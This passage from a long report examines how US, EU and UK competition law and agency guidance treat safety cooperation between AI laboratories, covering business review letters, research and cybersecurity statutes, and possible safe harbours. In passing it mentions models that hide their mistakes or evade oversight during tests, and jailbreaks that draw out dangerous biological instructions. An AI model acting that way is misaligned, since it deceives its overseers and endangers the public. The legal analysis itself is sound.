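On 23 February 2026, under the Trump administration, the agencies opened a public inquiry into new guidance. They asked for comments by 24 April on which topics needed guidance, which new technologies and business models it should cover, and which legal and economic developments to consider. Assefi called a replacement "key to promoting certainty", and Ferguson blamed the withdrawal of the earlier guidance on "spite and resentment".

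In March, the law firm Winston & Strawn noted in *FTC And DOJ Request Public Comments* (2026) that the agencies had not said whether or when they would issue new guidelines. They were still revising the guidelines on 1 July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). As of early December, they do not appear to have published a replacement.

New general guidelines might not help the laboratories much. The inquiry's example topics include algorithmic pricing, data sharing and labour collaborations, but not AI safety. Guidelines for every industry would probably cover sharing customer data before they covered warning a rival about a model that hides its mistakes. Mondaq's *The FTC And DOJ Seek Public Comment On Antitrust Guidance* (2026) suggests that the agencies may divide the subject among several documents. That would help the laboratories more, because the agencies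 could then write a short statement on AI safety without first settling their views on joint ventures in general.

### The 2014 statement on cybersecurity

In April 2014 the agencies published a short policy statement on a closely related subject, the sharing of cybersecurity information. Any company may consult it without applying to the agencies. Its central assurance is that "properly designed sharing of cyber threat information should not raise antitrust concerns".

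The agencies reasoned that companies share threat signatures, signs of an attack and defensive measures to protect their networks, and that this highly technical information reveals very little about prices, costs, output, customers or plans. It therefore hardly helps a competitor predict what the sender will do next. The agencies would still apply the rule of reason, but they expected to find little harm and a clear benefit.

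This reasoning applies well to jailbreaks and attack signatures. It applies only partly to a finding about an unreleased model's dangerous capabilities, because sharing the finding helps other laboratories defend themselves but also gives them information about the sender's next product. It hardly applies to a training or launch date.

The statement is also about attacks, and a model that evades oversight during a laboratory's ordinary test has not been attacked. The technical details might be as harmless to share as those of an attack, and a lawyer could reasonably argue by analogy that the statement applies, but the agencies did not write it with such a case in mind.

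The 2014 statement is still in force. When the Justice Department and FTC withdrew the general guidelines in 2024, they said in a footnote that they stood by their 2014 assessment, and Woodward alluded to the statement when he discussed AI safety in September 2026. But the method behind its conclusion is in the withdrawn guidelines. This matters little to a company sharing ordinary threat signatures, but a laboratory with a harder case needs the method and has to look for it in court decisions.

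The agencies issued the statement in 2014, about 20 months before the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, although Mondaq presents the Act as the statement's background. In 2014 the agencies explained how they applied ordinary antitrust law, and companies that relied on the statement had no exemption.

A policy statement can also explain an exemption that Congress has passed. In January 2025, for example, the FTC published its reading of the antitrust exemption for workers who organise. If Congress passes an exemption for AI security information, the agencies could issue a similar statement explaining which exchanges they think it covers. They could not extend the exemption to pacing agreements if Congress left those out.

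### Business review letters

A laboratory whose plan falls outside the 2014 statement can ask the Justice Department about that plan in particular. Anyone may request a business review letter. The procedure works as follows:

1. The company describes its plan in writing to the Department's antitrust division. The plan has to concern future conduct.
2. It supplies all relevant data, including who the participants are and how important they are in their markets, and anything else the division requests.
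3. The division investigates. It may also speak to customers and competitors.
4. The division states whether it presently intends to challenge the plan, declines to consider the request, or takes another position it thinks appropriate.
5. It publishes its answer and the request, although the company can ask it to keep sensitive information confidential.

Only a signed letter counts as clearance, because the Department's rules forbid giving clearance orally. The meeting that Woodward offered the laboratories could help them prepare a request but could not replace a letter.

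Members of the Frontier Model Forum have been sharing information since March 2025, and the division could decline to review this existing practice because a plan must concern the future. The Forum could instead ask about an extension, such as a plan to admit more companies or to share findings about unreleased models. A letter would also be most useful for such extensions.

*Better to Ask for Permission or Roll the Enforcement Dice* (2026), a guide to the procedure by the law firm Morrison Foerster, reports that the division issued more than 150 letters between 1991 and 2021, about five a year, and usually answered within three to six months. The programme was then inactive until 8 July 2026, when Dina Kallay, a deputy assistant attorney general, announced its return and gave companies an "open invitation" to apply. The firm warns that answers may now take longer because the division is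 short of staff.

The division can work much faster when it chooses to. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, it and the FTC promised to aim to answer requests about public health projects within seven days of receiving the necessary information. Morrison Foerster counts nine letters in 2020, whereas companies had submitted fewer than five requests a year from 2009 to 2019. A similar promise for serious AI flaws would make letters useful for urgent plans, but of little use for a phone call that has to take place the same afternoon.

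In 2013, the division said it had "no present intention" to challenge a proposed joint venture between a fuel company and an aviation company, even though the venture would be the only provider of flight support services at a Connecticut airport. It reached this position partly because it did not expect the venture to harm competition. A small number of competitors therefore does not necessarily rule out a favourable answer, but a laboratory will have to explain its market in detail.

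#### Two letters on cyber threats

The closest precedents for AI safety are about exchanging cybersecurity information. In October 2000 the Justice Department's Antitrust Division told the Electric Power Research Institute, a non-profit research organisation, that it did not intend to challenge the Institute's plan for energy companies to share good security practice and information about weaknesses in their systems. The Institute had promised to limit the exchange to physical and computer security and to ban discussion of prices, purchasing and future product innovation. The division also said that customers could benefit if the exchange reduced companies' security costs. In their 2014 statement on sharing cybersecurity information, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission cited this letter and confirmed that its analysis was still current.

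In October 2014 the division gave a similar answer to CyberPoint, a security company that planned a platform called TruSTAR. Members would report attacks anonymously, compare them with other members' reports and work together on defences. The reports would contain technical information about threats, not competitively sensitive information such as prices.

Both letters are encouraging for laboratories that want to exchange attack signatures. CyberPoint's plan is also a useful model for the Frontier Model Forum, because an operator that does not compete with the members received the reports and concealed who had sent them. Concealing the sender would be harder in the Forum, which has only six members.

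The power companies' ban on discussing future product innovation would be much harder for AI laboratories to work under. Power companies sell electricity and mostly report weaknesses in equipment they buy, so they can describe a faulty control system without revealing their product plans. A laboratory that reports a dangerous ability in an unreleased model is describing its next product. Laboratories could accept the same ban when sharing information about jailbreaks and account attacks, but to share findings about unreleased models, they would have to ask the division for something that neither letter approved.

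#### The withdrawal of a 1987 letter

On 5 August 2026, four weeks after reviving the programme, the Justice Department withdrew a 1987 letter to Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS), a proxy adviser that advises investors how to vote at company meetings. The Department pointed out that ISS and its main competitor now control more than 90% of the market.

DOJ withdrew the letter partly because the facts had changed. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *DOJ Withdraws Antitrust Guidance for Proxy Advisory Industry* says the original letter depended on the limited scope of ISS's services in what was then a new industry. Politics may also have played a part. Godoy reported for Reuters that President Trump had called for an antitrust investigation of proxy advisers. The withdrawal did not declare ISS's conduct illegal, but A&O Shearman's *DOJ Withdraws Longstanding Business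 Review Letter Issued to Institutional Shareholder Services* (2026) notes that it may signal further antitrust scrutiny of the industry.

The letter lasted 39 years, which suggests that such letters have some value. Still, AI laboratories have reason to expect theirs to last for less time, because their industry is new and their products and market shares change much faster than those of proxy advisers did. A letter about today's six Forum members might no longer fit the facts after a merger or a very successful model. Some laboratories also have openly political disputes with the government. Laboratories could reduce the risk by asking about a narrow plan that does not depend on market shares, such as exchanging attack signatures, and by returning to the division whenever the plan changes.

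#### Whether a letter is worth requesting

No AI laboratory has publicly announced that it has requested a letter. A request could still be pending, since the division normally publishes requests only when it answers them. Koenig reported that some AI companies want an exemption for a coordinated slowdown. They have little reason to request a letter, because the division would probably not give a favourable answer, and its refusal would be public.

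A favourable letter still has more practical value than its careful wording suggests. According to its rules, the Department has never brought criminal charges over conduct covered by such a letter when the company had disclosed everything. This matters to the researchers and managers who talk to other laboratories, because a criminal violation of the Sherman Act can lead to prison. The letter also requires the companies to write down exactly what they will and will not share, which gives their staff rules to follow.

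However, the letter doesn't bind courts or private plaintiffs, and plaintiffs can learn from it what the companies are doing. The plaintiffs in *Buist v. Anthropic* already treat a request for a waiver as evidence of coordination. A request for a letter would look better in court than a request for a waiver if it describes a narrow plan with safeguards, but plaintiffs could quote a careless sentence about "pacing" for years.

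For these reasons a letter seems well suited to a standing arrangement between several companies, which can share the cost and wait a few months. It seems less suited to a single two-week test between two laboratories, because the model might be on sale before the answer arrived.

### Advisory opinions from the FTC

A company can use a separate FTC procedure to ask for an advisory opinion on something it plans to do. The request must identify the companies and describe the plan fully, because the FTC does not answer hypothetical questions. The FTC also normally declines if the plan is already under investigation or if answering would require an extensive investigation of its own. Its rules set no deadline for responding.

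The commissioners take requests that raise a substantial or new legal question or are of significant public interest, and their staff may answer other requests. An AI safety arrangement could qualify for an answer from the commissioners on both grounds.

An opinion from the commissioners gives a company some protection even if they later withdraw it. They will not act against the company for what it did in good faith while relying on the opinion, provided that it disclosed all the relevant facts and stops promptly when told to. A staff opinion carries no such promise, and the commissioners remain free to bring a case.

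An opinion from the commissioners therefore gives more protection for past conduct than a business review letter does. But it does not bind the Justice Department, the only one of the two agencies that can bring criminal charges, and a letter from the Department does not bind the FTC. In practice the agencies divide cases and seldom pursue the same conduct. A laboratory whose plan resembles cyber-threat sharing would probably do better with the Department, which has already answered two such requests. If it wants protection against a change of policy, it has a reason to try the commissioners first.

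### Two statutes that go further

Congress has passed two laws that protect some cooperation of this kind. Unlike guidance, they apply in court whatever the agencies think.

#### Joint research and testing

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act protects companies that do research together. Its definition of a joint venture includes contracts for experiments, systematic study, the testing of engineering techniques, and the collection and exchange of research information. A contract between AI laboratories to test each other's models, or to develop a common test for dangerous behaviour, could plausibly qualify as a joint venture.

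The Act requires courts to judge a qualifying project under the rule of reason, even in a case under similar state law. If the companies also notify the Justice Department and the FTC within 90 days of signing their agreement, anyone who wins a damages claim over conduct covered by the notice can recover only the actual loss, plus interest and legal costs, instead of three times the loss.

A notice has to name the participants and describe the project's nature and objectives, and the agencies publish a summary of it. Because the agencies do not have to approve the project, notification is much faster than a business review. It also helps protect participants against private plaintiffs, who are not bound by a business review letter. OpenAI and Anthropic could file a notice soon after signing the agreement they were reportedly negotiating in September. The drawback is that the public learns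 of the arrangement, but the two companies seem willing to discuss theirs publicly anyway.

The Act is less useful for other forms of cooperation. It does not cover the exchange of information about costs, prices, sales or marketing unless the research reasonably requires it, and it generally excludes agreements that restrict how participants market their other products. A promise to delay a launch would be hard to present as joint research. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* therefore counts the Act among statutes that offer only partial protection. Even if a project qualifies, the companies may have to defend a long and expensive case.

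#### Information on cyber threats

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 goes further by exempting private companies from antitrust law when, within the Act's terms, they exchange cyber threat indicators and defensive measures for cybersecurity purposes or help each other prevent, investigate or reduce a threat. The exemption also covers state antitrust law to the extent that law is consistent with federal law. The Act does not permit price fixing, the division of markets, boycotts, or exchanges of price information, customer lists or plans for future competition.

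The Act's definitions cover threats to the security of an information system or the information in it, so they fit attacks on computer systems better than many AI risks. An attempt to steal a model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, is clearly such a threat. It is less clear whether the definitions cover a jailbreak that makes a model explain how to grow a dangerous virus, because the system may keep working normally and the attacker may steal nothing. A lawyer could argue that the jailbreak defeats a security control, but a court might decide that the Act does not cover harm to people from a model's answers. The definitions fit even less well when a model misbehaves on its own.

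The bill from Senators Schiff and Banks would address this gap. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety* (2026), the bill would let AI companies share information about loss of control over AI systems, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese companies' attempts to extract data. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety As Industry Faces Pressure* cites a September Bloomberg report, based on a person familiar with the matter, that lawmakers had added the bill to an annual defence bill. The bill covers information sharing, so it would not protect an agreement to delay a model in response to what was shared.

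The 2015 Act has also become less dependable because it expires unless Congress extends it. Its original term ended on 30 September 2025, and it lapsed for several weeks until Congress restored it. Congress then passed short extensions, including one that ran to 30 September 2026. A laboratory can therefore rely on the exemption in December 2026 only if a further extension covers the date of its exchange. Exchanges made while the Act was in force remain protected after it expires. During a gap, laboratories can still rely on the 2014 statement for ordinary threat information, but it gives them only the agencies' assurance and does not prevent a private suit.

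### Whom each instrument binds

No form of guidance stops private plaintiffs from claiming treble damages, which is the largest gap in the protection it gives. Guidance does not bind state attorneys general either, and a state that already distrusts federal AI policy may give the guidance little weight.

A private plaintiff generally has four years to claim damages, so laboratories that share information in December 2026 could still face a claim in December 2030, almost two years into the next presidential term. By then, the agencies may have withdrawn the guidance that the laboratories relied on, and may even support the plaintiffs in court. Records of the guidance as it stood at the time, and of how the laboratories stayed within it, would help to prove their good intentions but would not give them immunity.

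The laboratories can reduce these risks by using different instruments for different work. The 2014 statement and, when it is in force, the 2015 Act are enough for sharing most attack signatures. For joint testing, notification under the research Act costs little and removes the threat of treble damages. A business review letter is most useful for a standing arrangement to share findings about dangerous capabilities, because neither the statement nor the statutes clearly cover those findings.

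| Instrument | Federal agencies | States | Private plaintiffs | A later administration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General guidelines (withdrawn in 2024) | Explained how both agencies expected to use their discretion | Not bound | Not bound; could claim treble damages | Can issue new ones or withdraw them |
| 2014 policy statement | Both agencies see no concern in properly designed sharing of threat information | Not bound | Not bound; can claim treble damages | Can withdraw it |
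| Business review letter | The Justice Department states its present intention; the FTC is not bound | Not bound | Not bound; can claim treble damages | Can withdraw it and bring a case |
| FTC advisory opinion | The commissioners protect good-faith reliance on their own opinion, but not on a staff opinion; the Justice Department is not bound | Not bound | Not bound; can claim treble damages | Can withdraw it; the company must then stop promptly |
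| National Cooperative Research and Production Act | Must meet the rule of reason in court | Must meet the rule of reason; only actual damages after notification | Must meet the rule of reason; only actual damages after notification | Cannot change it without Congress |
| Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, when in force | Have no antitrust case over a covered exchange | Have no case under state antitrust law that is consistent with federal law | Have no antitrust claim over a covered exchange | Cannot change it without Congress, which can let it expire |

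## Competition guidance in the European Union and the United Kingdom

AI laboratories sell the same models in Europe and the United States, but a letter from the US Justice Department does not protect them in Europe. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements that restrict competition in the EU market, wherever the companies have their headquarters. The European Commission and national authorities enforce it, and the Commission can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover. The United Kingdom kept almost the same prohibition when it left the EU. Its Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) has since published guidance on environmental agreements, which could serve as a model for guidance on AI safety.

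### How Article 101 works

An authority first asks, under Article 101(1), whether an agreement has the object or the effect of restricting competition. Agreements that fix prices or limit output usually restrict competition by object, so the authority doesn't have to prove harm. For other agreements, it compares the market with how it would have looked without the agreement.

Companies can still defend a restrictive agreement under Article 101(3), but they have to prove four things:

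1. The agreement improves production or distribution, or promotes technical or economic progress.
2. The restrictions are indispensable to those benefits.
3. Consumers receive a fair share of the benefits.
4. The companies cannot use the agreement to eliminate competition for a substantial part of the products.

Until 2004, companies could notify the European Commission of an agreement and ask for an exemption. They now have to judge for themselves whether an agreement meets the conditions for exemption. To help them, the Commission publishes guidelines on cooperation between competitors, known as the Horizontal Guidelines. The current version is *Guidelines on the applicability of Article 101* (2023).

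A US court applying the rule of reason considers much the same evidence but assigns the burden of proof differently. The plaintiff must identify a less harmful way of achieving the same benefit, such as using an independent evaluator instead of direct testing, whereas in the EU, companies defending a restrictive agreement must prove that no such alternative existed. The Commission also weighs benefits against harm only under Article 101(3), and explicitly rejects a "rule of reason" at the first step, under Article 101(1).

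EU law has no exact equivalent of the US per se rule, because companies may invoke Article 101(3) even for a restriction by object. Laboratories could therefore defend a coordinated pause in Europe with arguments that a US court might refuse to consider, but the defence would probably still fail. The Commission defines consumers as the companies' customers and later purchasers, so the laboratories would have to show that these people gained more from the pause than they lost. Protecting everyone else from a catastrophe would count for little. If the pause included all the leading laboratories, they would also struggle to show that competition survived it.

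In 2021 the European Commission treated an agreement among five carmakers as a cartel. The carmakers were lawfully developing parts for an exhaust-cleaning system together, but they also agreed not to make the system work better than the law required. Laboratories could similarly develop safety tests together, but a promise not to improve their models beyond a certain level would restrict technical development in much the same way. Although their motive would be better than the carmakers', they would have to prove under Article 101(3) that customers benefited.

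### When one company's disclosure is enough

Unlike Section 1 of the Sherman Act, Article 101 also covers concerted practices, in which companies knowingly cooperate instead of competing but never reach an agreement. A single disclosure of competitively sensitive information can be enough, because the law presumes that a rival that accepts the information takes it into account when deciding what to do next.

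If someone giving a safety warning by phone mentions that a launch has slipped by a month, the listener cannot safely stay silent and carry on with the technical discussion. The European Commission advises companies to object immediately, have the objection recorded, and leave the conversation if the other side continues. It also recommends setting an agenda beforehand and perhaps bringing a competition lawyer, which is easier for a scheduled meeting than for an emergency.

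Public statements carry some risk too. The Commission tells companies to avoid announcing "strategic steps that are dependent on the actions of their (potential) competitors". Anthropic's research institute came close to doing this when it linked a pause by the company to a verified pause by its rivals. Anthropic could reply that it was contributing to a public policy debate, which the Commission does not generally consider commercially sensitive. That defence seems good if Anthropic was addressing a proposal to governments, but weaker if it was telling rivals what they would have to do for it to delay its own models.

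### A shared test suite

EU law protects joint research more firmly than the withdrawn US safety zones did. Under Regulation 2023/1066, the research and development block exemption, a qualifying agreement is lawful without individual assessment, and national courts must respect this. The regulation defines research to include systematic study, experiments and the technical testing of products.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could, for example, jointly write a suite of tests for dangerous behaviour, which each would then run on its own models. If the companies compete in the market that their research would improve, their combined share of that market must not exceed 25% when they sign the agreement. For a test suite, that market is arguably evaluation tools, not chatbots. If at most one of the three sells such tools or is likely to within three years, they do not count as competitors for this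 purpose, and no market share limit applies. An authority might object that testing is part of making a model, so shares of the model market should count too. If the three companies were instead developing a safer way to train models, that objection would be very hard to answer, and their combined share of the model market would almost certainly exceed 25%.

The regulation also sets conditions for the contract:

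| Condition | What it means for the test suite |
|---|---|
| Every participant gets full access to the final results, for further research and for use | No laboratory can keep the best tests from the other two |
| If the participants do not exploit the results jointly, each gets access to any existing know-how it needs to use them | If the tests only work with Anthropic's automated tester, Anthropic has to share that tool, though it may charge a reasonable fee |
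| Participants remain free to do other research in unrelated fields, and in the same field once the project ends | A laboratory can later write a competing suite |
| The agreement does not limit output or sales, apart from a few exceptions for joint production and marketing | The laboratories cannot promise to withhold a model that fails |

Breaking the last condition has especially serious consequences, because an agreement that limits output loses the exemption entirely, even for its harmless parts. Laboratories that want both a test suite and a rule about releases should therefore put them in separate contracts, though an authority could still assess the two together.

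The European Commission can withdraw the exemption if, for example, too few independent projects remain in the same field. Withdrawal applies only to the future, so the laboratories would not be punished for having relied on the exemption until then. A project that never qualified for the exemption is not necessarily unlawful. According to the Commission, research agreements rarely restrict competition if each company uses the results on its own.

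If the laboratories want the whole industry to adopt their tests, the guidelines on standards also apply. A standard generally raises no concern if any competitor can help write it, the procedure is transparent, nobody has to comply, and everyone can use it on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms. The standards body that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google reportedly plan could meet these conditions, but only if companies such as Cohere can take part in choosing the tests. If the members then pressed other developers not to sell models that failed the tests, the Commission would probably treat this as a restriction by object.

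A separate chapter covers sustainability agreements and is more permissive about binding commitments. Participants in a sustainability standard may commit to following it, provided that they remain free to exceed it, outsiders can join, and the companies exchange no more sensitive information than necessary. The standard must also either avoid a significant rise in price or loss of quality, or cover no more than 20% of the market. The Commission defines sustainability broadly enough to include human rights and resilient infrastructure, so a lawyer could argue that it covers AI safety. No AI laboratory appears to have tested that argument with the Commission.

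### An exchange of incident reports

The European Commission lists health and safety among the topics that are generally not commercially sensitive, which gives laboratories a fairly good basis for sharing reports on safety incidents. However, the Commission is referring to non-confidential technical issues that concern the whole industry. A report that a common training method taught a model to hide its mistakes fits this description reasonably well. A report that also reveals what an unreleased model can do is closer to an exchange about future product characteristics, which the Commission has treated as a restriction of competition by object.

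The companies can reduce the risk by sending reports to a trustee, an independent third party that removes identifying details before passing on the lesson. The Commission also recommends clean teams. In past cases, it has treated company data more than a year old as historical, but waiting a year would be a long delay for a warning about an AI model.

Its example of a medicine shortage is closer to an AI emergency. Manufacturers give a consultant information on supply, demand and capacity, and the consultant combines the figures before returning them. If the manufacturers need to exchange more, they share only what is indispensable, keep records, and stop once the shortage is no longer urgent. Laboratories could write a similar rule for an attack that affects several of their models. The rule would let a security team share otherwise sensitive details, such as which unreleased model is vulnerable,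 until the laboratories had contained the attack.

If the reports contain strategically important information, the leading companies may also put a smaller rival at a serious disadvantage by excluding it. The Commission raised this concern about an Irish insurance database whose participants held 98% of the market. Fair and transparent criteria for access would reduce this risk for the Frontier Model Forum.

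Article 101 does not apply to conduct that national law requires, but it still applies when an authority merely encourages companies to cooperate. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI therefore cannot by itself exempt an agreement between its signatories from Article 101.

### The Commission's guidance letters

A laboratory with a question that the guidelines don't answer can ask the Commission for an informal guidance letter. The question has to be new or unresolved, and an answer has to be useful beyond the company's own case, for example because the agreement is economically important or serves an EU priority. The Commission can still decline if it has other enforcement priorities. The Dutch law firm De Brauw (2025) explains that the letters give the Commission's observations on the facts presented and leave the companies to complete their own assessment. The letters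 do not bind national authorities or courts.

The Commission relaxed the conditions for informal guidance letters in 2022, but issued none for almost three years. According to De Brauw, companies seemed to have submitted no sustainability plans for review in that time. Arnold & Porter's *First Informal Guidance Letters on Sustainability-Related Agreements* (2025) reports that the Commission issued the first two letters on 9 July 2025. One concerned carmakers that wanted to negotiate patent licences together, and the other port operators that wanted to cooperate on buying electric equipment. The Commission appears to have issued no letter on AI safety as of early December 2026.

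Both letters approved the companies' plans. Freshfields' *European Commission gives informal guidance on port equipment sustainability agreement* points out that both groups are open and voluntary and cooperate on what they buy rather than what they sell. A test suite open to any developer resembles these plans in some ways, since it is a tool for making models and leaves each company to sell its own. An exchange of findings about unreleased models resembles them much less.

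Cleary Gottlieb's *EU Competition Enforcement in 2025* takes the letters as a sign that the Commission has become more willing to talk to businesses informally, in support of industrial policy and lower emissions. Laboratories would have to persuade the Commission that AI safety deserves the same attention. The EU already imposes safety duties on developers of the most capable models, which should help laboratories argue that AI safety is an EU priority.

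### The UK guidance on green agreements

The CMA found in 2022 that businesses wanted more clarity about how they could cooperate on environmental goals. It responded in October 2023 with its *Green Agreements Guidance*, in which it interprets the law more generously and offers individual advice, neither of which required a new statute.

UK law allows restrictive agreements under the same four conditions as Article 101(3), one of which is that consumers receive a fair share of the benefits. The CMA normally counts only benefits to customers in the affected market. Its main innovation is to count benefits to all UK consumers when an agreement combats climate change. If delivery companies agreed to use only electric vans, their customers might pay more, but the CMA would count the benefit of lower carbon emissions to all UK consumers. It would count cleaner air only so far as it benefited the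 companies' customers. The law firm Pinsent Masons explains that the CMA adds the two kinds of benefit together and weighs the total against the harm to competition.

According to Foot Anstey's *New CMA guidance on green agreements*, the CMA says it treats climate agreements differently because of the size of the risk, the degree of public concern, and the UK's binding national and international commitments.

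Companies that remain unsure can describe their plan to the CMA, preferably at an early stage, and get an informal opinion under what the CMA calls its open-door policy. Trade associations, charities and other non-governmental organisations can apply too. The CMA published its first opinion in December 2023. Its second, in March 2024, answered a request from the conservation charity WWF-UK, which wanted supermarkets to commit jointly to getting more of their suppliers to set net-zero targets. Slaughter and May's *The CMA issues informal guidance on WWF-UK's proposal for grocery retailers* describes the plan.

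WWF-UK waited almost a year for this answer. Ashurst's *CMA publishes informal guidance under Green Agreements Guidance* reports that the charity applied on 29 March 2023, before the CMA had finalised its guidance, and that the CMA asked for more information at least three times. The CMA did accept rough estimates and proxies for the benefits, because it knew that few data were available.

The CMA promises not to fine companies over a plan if it raises no concerns or the companies resolve them, even if it later takes action. DWF's *CMA publishes guide for businesses seeking informal guidance* presents this as an answer to the fear that green agreements aren't worth the legal risk. The promise covers only the CMA's own fines. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *CMA issues first informal guidance to assist businesses in implementing sustainability agreements* (2023) warns that regulators in other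 jurisdictions can still act and others can still bring claims.

At least two published opinions show that the procedure works, but they are weak evidence that it changes how much companies cooperate. Taylor writes in *CMA Guidance on Green Agreements only goes so far* that one leading competition lawyer doubted from the start that the guidance would make much difference.

### Which features would carry over to AI safety

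Most of the procedure would carry over easily. The CMA could offer laboratories early advice, publish its answers and promise not to fine companies that follow them, without having to put a value on safety. Allowing charities and trade associations to apply would be particularly useful. The Frontier Model Forum or an independent evaluator could describe a plan on behalf of several laboratories, which would then have less reason to discuss it with each other first. The CMA would have to work much faster than it did for WWF-UK, because many models stay at the frontier for less than a year.

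The rule on benefits is harder to adapt because the UK has no binding target for AI risk comparable to its legal commitment to net zero, so the CMA would have to make more of the political judgement itself. Still, counting benefits to the whole population makes at least as much sense for AI catastrophes as for climate change, since most of the possible victims are not the laboratories' customers. The risk is arguably large enough to justify the same treatment, and the public is concerned about it.

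The benefit of a safety agreement would also lack an official monetary value. The UK government publishes a value for each tonne of carbon, which officials use to assess policies. At £250 a tonne, an agreement that saved 40,000 tonnes would be worth £10 million, and the CMA could compare that with the extra cost to customers. A safety agreement might cost customers £5 million and make a £100 billion disaster slightly less likely. Its expected benefit would exceed that cost, at £10 million, if it reduced the probability by one in 10,000, but would be only £1 million if the reduction were one in 100,000, and nobody can currently tell which figure is right.

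Laboratories could measure some smaller benefits, such as how many account attacks they blocked after a warning or how much faster they repaired a flaw. The CMA's acceptance of proxies is encouraging, but the CMA counts only an agreement's benefits beyond those that would have occurred without it. Mayer Brown's *The CMA's Open-Door Policy on Green Agreements* (2024) highlights this point for applicants.

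AI safety guidance could avoid most of this difficulty by focusing on cooperation that does not restrict competition. Sharing attack signatures or writing voluntary tests usually needs no justification, so no one has to estimate the value of the benefits. The climate rule would matter mainly for pacing agreements, where estimates of the benefits are least reliable.

Neither authority appears to have published a statement on safety cooperation between AI laboratories in 2025 or 2026. Their work on AI has mostly concerned other dangers to competition. In a November 2026 review, Mayer Brown describes European investigations of pricing algorithms and close attention to large technology companies that hire whole AI teams from smaller ones. In February 2026, the CMA began investigating hotel chains suspected of sharing information through a common data provider. A laboratory's lawyer could reasonably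 infer that the CMA will look closely at any information exchange through an intermediary, including one set up for safety.

### Cleared in one jurisdiction, exposed in another

A group of companies may need approval from more than one authority for the same plan. Germany's competition authority cleared the carmakers' licensing group in June 2024, and the Commission issued its own letter more than a year later, according to Steptoe's *Guidance in Uncharted Territory*. The two authorities agreed, but the companies could not have known that in advance.

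AI laboratories could easily receive conflicting answers from different competition authorities. If the Justice Department sent the Frontier Model Forum a favourable letter about sharing findings on unreleased models, the Commission could learn of the exchange from the published letter and still treat it as sharing information about future product characteristics. The US statute that exempts exchanges of cyber-threat information has no force in Europe. Similarly, an opinion from the CMA would not stop an American customer from claiming treble damages. Felstead reports that laboratories fear both domestic and global regulators, but a change in US policy would address only the fear of domestic ones.

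The Commission and the CMA could also disagree. The Commission accepts wider social benefits only if the people who receive them substantially overlap with the customers harmed by the agreement. The CMA drops this requirement for climate agreements. If the CMA extended that exception to AI, it might approve a safety agreement for protecting the whole population, while the Commission might reject the same agreement because the laboratories' customers did not benefit enough to make up for the harm to them.

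A legal duty to pause carries less competition-law risk than an agreement to pause, but it could still create some risk abroad. EU law provides a defence for conduct that national legislation requires, but an order from a US regulator probably would not qualify. A laboratory that obeyed such an order on its own would face little risk, because it would not have agreed anything with other laboratories. The risk would arise if several laboratories met to work out how to comply.

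Limiting an arrangement to one country is rarely practical. Laboratories release the same model in many places, and a security team that learns a rival's launch date elsewhere still knows it when dealing with European customers. The cautious approach is to follow the strictest rule everywhere, which for information exchange will often be the EU's. That is workable for sharing attack signatures, but it could stop laboratories from sharing the most important findings, those about unreleased models.

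For those findings, the laboratories could send the same description to the Justice Department, the Commission and the CMA at once, and allow the three to discuss it. In 2024 these authorities signed a joint statement of principles on competition in generative AI, as Knobloch reported in *AI*. A similar statement on safety would not bind courts, but it could specify which details a laboratory may include in a warning that will reach all three jurisdictions.

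## How a guidance text is drafted

Guidance would have to specify what a laboratory may put in a warning, whether the American, European and British authorities issued it jointly or the US agencies issued it alone. According to Mondaq, the Justice Department was considering updated guidance in the autumn of 2026, but as of early December neither it nor the FTC appears to have published a draft on AI safety. The agencies could draw on proposals that several think tanks sent to their public inquiry, and on a bill in Congress containing definitions that an agency could copy almost word for word.

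### Four proposals

The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market research group, asked the agencies in May for a safe harbour, meaning a description of conduct they would not ordinarily challenge. The safe harbour would cover cybersecurity as well as AI safety problems such as hallucinations and model drift (a gradual change in how a model behaves). To describe its limits, the Institute quotes a list by Alden Abbott, a former FTC general counsel.

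ICLE proposes several safe harbours. It would restore the old 20% limit on combined market share and set a 25% limit for joint research. If the participants' shares later exceeded the limit, the project would stay protected for two more calendar years. ICLE would set no market-share limit for exchanges of technical cyber-threat information or for pooled data that an independent party administers.

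In his March article, Felstead wants the agencies to reissue their general guidelines with explicit safe harbours for AI safety research. He leaves pauses to Congress, which could amend the research statute to allow output restrictions that respond to a specific danger, such as a newly discovered flaw. Any such restriction would need a time limit and a review process.

The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), from Senators Schiff and Banks, comes closest to a finished text. As introduced in July, it covers the information sharing that press reports describe and also exempts agreements to delay or limit the development or release of AI, if the companies first notify the Justice Department in writing. It would therefore protect some pacing agreements, unless lawmakers have since removed that exemption. The Law Reform Institute, whose members wrote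 Just Security's article, developed its own legislative proposal in 2025.

| Proposal | Form | What it would protect | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive Enterprise Institute | A safe harbour in new guidelines | Work on AI safety and security, broadly defined | Abbott's list of excluded conduct |
| ICLE | Several safe harbours in new guidelines | Small collaborations; some data sharing at any market share | Market shares, or an independent administrator and no current commercial data |
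| Felstead | New guidelines, business review letters and an amended statute | Safety research; pauses only if Congress acts | For pauses, a specific trigger, a time limit and review |
| Schiff and Banks | A statutory exemption | Sharing and assistance on six kinds of risk; agreements to delay or limit AI | Exclusive purpose, internal controls and, for delays, advance notice |

### Nine clauses, each with two ways to go wrong

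A complete guidance text needs clauses on at least nine matters. The wordings below are illustrations, some so narrow that they protect too little cooperation and others so broad that they protect too much.

| Clause | Narrow wording | What goes wrong | Broad wording | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covered companies | "Members of the Frontier Model Forum" | It leaves out SpaceXAI and every startup | "Any company" | Companies with no models to protect can collect rivals' secrets |
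| Covered risks | "Attacks on computer networks" | It leaves out a model that hides its mistakes | "AI safety" | It takes in ordinary product quality |
| Covered information | "Threat signatures and IP addresses" | It leaves out most jailbreaks | "Information relevant to safety" | It lets in training schedules |
| Permitted purpose | "Solely to prevent harm" | Any commercial benefit disqualifies a useful warning | "To promote responsible AI" | It fits almost any agreement |
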